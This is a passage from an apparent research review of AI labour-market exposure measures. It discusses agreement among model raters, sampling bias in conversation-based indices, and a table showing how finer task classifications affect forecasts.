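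Models do not always disagree this much. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three newer models score 17,951 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 100, using a different rubric. The average occupation scored 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1, and the models' occupation scores had correlations of about 0.97. A graded scale probably helps, because raters who disagree slightly about a borderline task can give it similar scores instead of putting it in opposite classes. The correlations for individual tasks were lower, at 0.87 to 0.90 in the two comparisons with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Averaging over an occupation's tasks removes some of each model's random error, so scores for very small groups of tasks will contain more of it, which is a drawback of finer classifications.

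Exposure measures based on observed AI use depend heavily on whose use they record. Yin and Ogut built ten versions of Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, using conversation data from different Claude products and dates, as well as Copilot data. They ran the same regression on each version, using 13.1 million survey records from 2015 to 2024. The largest estimated employment effect was 1.9 times the smallest. With the earliest Claude consumer data, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment, and with the latest, a 0.22 point fall. When they used business customers' conversations instead, the estimates became positive but were not statistically significant.

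The main reason is who uses each product. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of business ones. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the conversations to match the workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 93% for the Claude-based measure and 42% for Copilot. The most exposed occupations also changed, from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. A hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund based on the original ranking would send 39% of its money to occupations that the reweighted ranking does not identify as exposed.

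Classification also contributes to these results. Five of the ten measures needed a crosswalk to the survey's occupation codes, which kept only 65.9% of the records. The dropped records included a higher share of men and graduates. This difference in samples could explain part of the 1.9, but not the change from 0.12 to 0.22, because the regressions behind that change differ only in the date of the conversation data.

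An occupation's exposure score can change greatly with the method. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi's index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* lowered court reporters from 0.96 on the 2023 scores to 0.21 and raised paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. It changed the scores of 72% of occupations by at least 0.05, which is about the spread among British workers who share an occupation. Analysts with limited time should usually repeat the scoring with other models before collecting finer task data, unless the question is about a specific group of workers within an occupation.

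In the table, † marks results that no study has tested by changing only the resolution. The figures beside it come from calculation or from studies that also changed the sample, the measure or the method.

| Forecast | What a finer classification does | Size where measured | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | Nothing, if the weights are right | Zero | Strong: arithmetic |
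| Ranking of occupations | Changes it little | Correlation of 0.92 after the ILO used a task list nine times as long | Moderate: one AI model scored both lists |
| Number of workers above a risk threshold | Raises or lowers it, depending on the threshold | † 38% to 9% of US jobs, an upper limit | Moderate: the regression also pulls scores together |
| Effect of exposure on employment | Same effect with a smaller margin of error, if the old scores were true averages | † Margin smaller by a tenth to two-thirds, by calculation | Strong in theory, untested on AI data |
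| The same effect when some workers have wrong codes | Raises it if coding improves, lowers it if finer codes cause more mistakes | † None published | Strong in theory, untested on AI data |
| Employment by age or seniority | Reveals losses that totals hide | † 19% gap at ages 22 to 25, none for experienced workers | Moderate: descriptive, and all ages share one score |
| Employment by employer | Separates replacement from a shift to other tasks | † −14% for the mean and +8% for dispersion, per standard deviation | Moderate: data end in 2023 |
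| Individual wages | Reveals winners and losers, if the codes follow people's skills | † None | Weak: one model, with no test on observed pay |
| National productivity | Little, if pay supplies the weights | † Zero by arithmetic, unless cost savings rise with exposure | Strong on the arithmetic, weak on the inputs |
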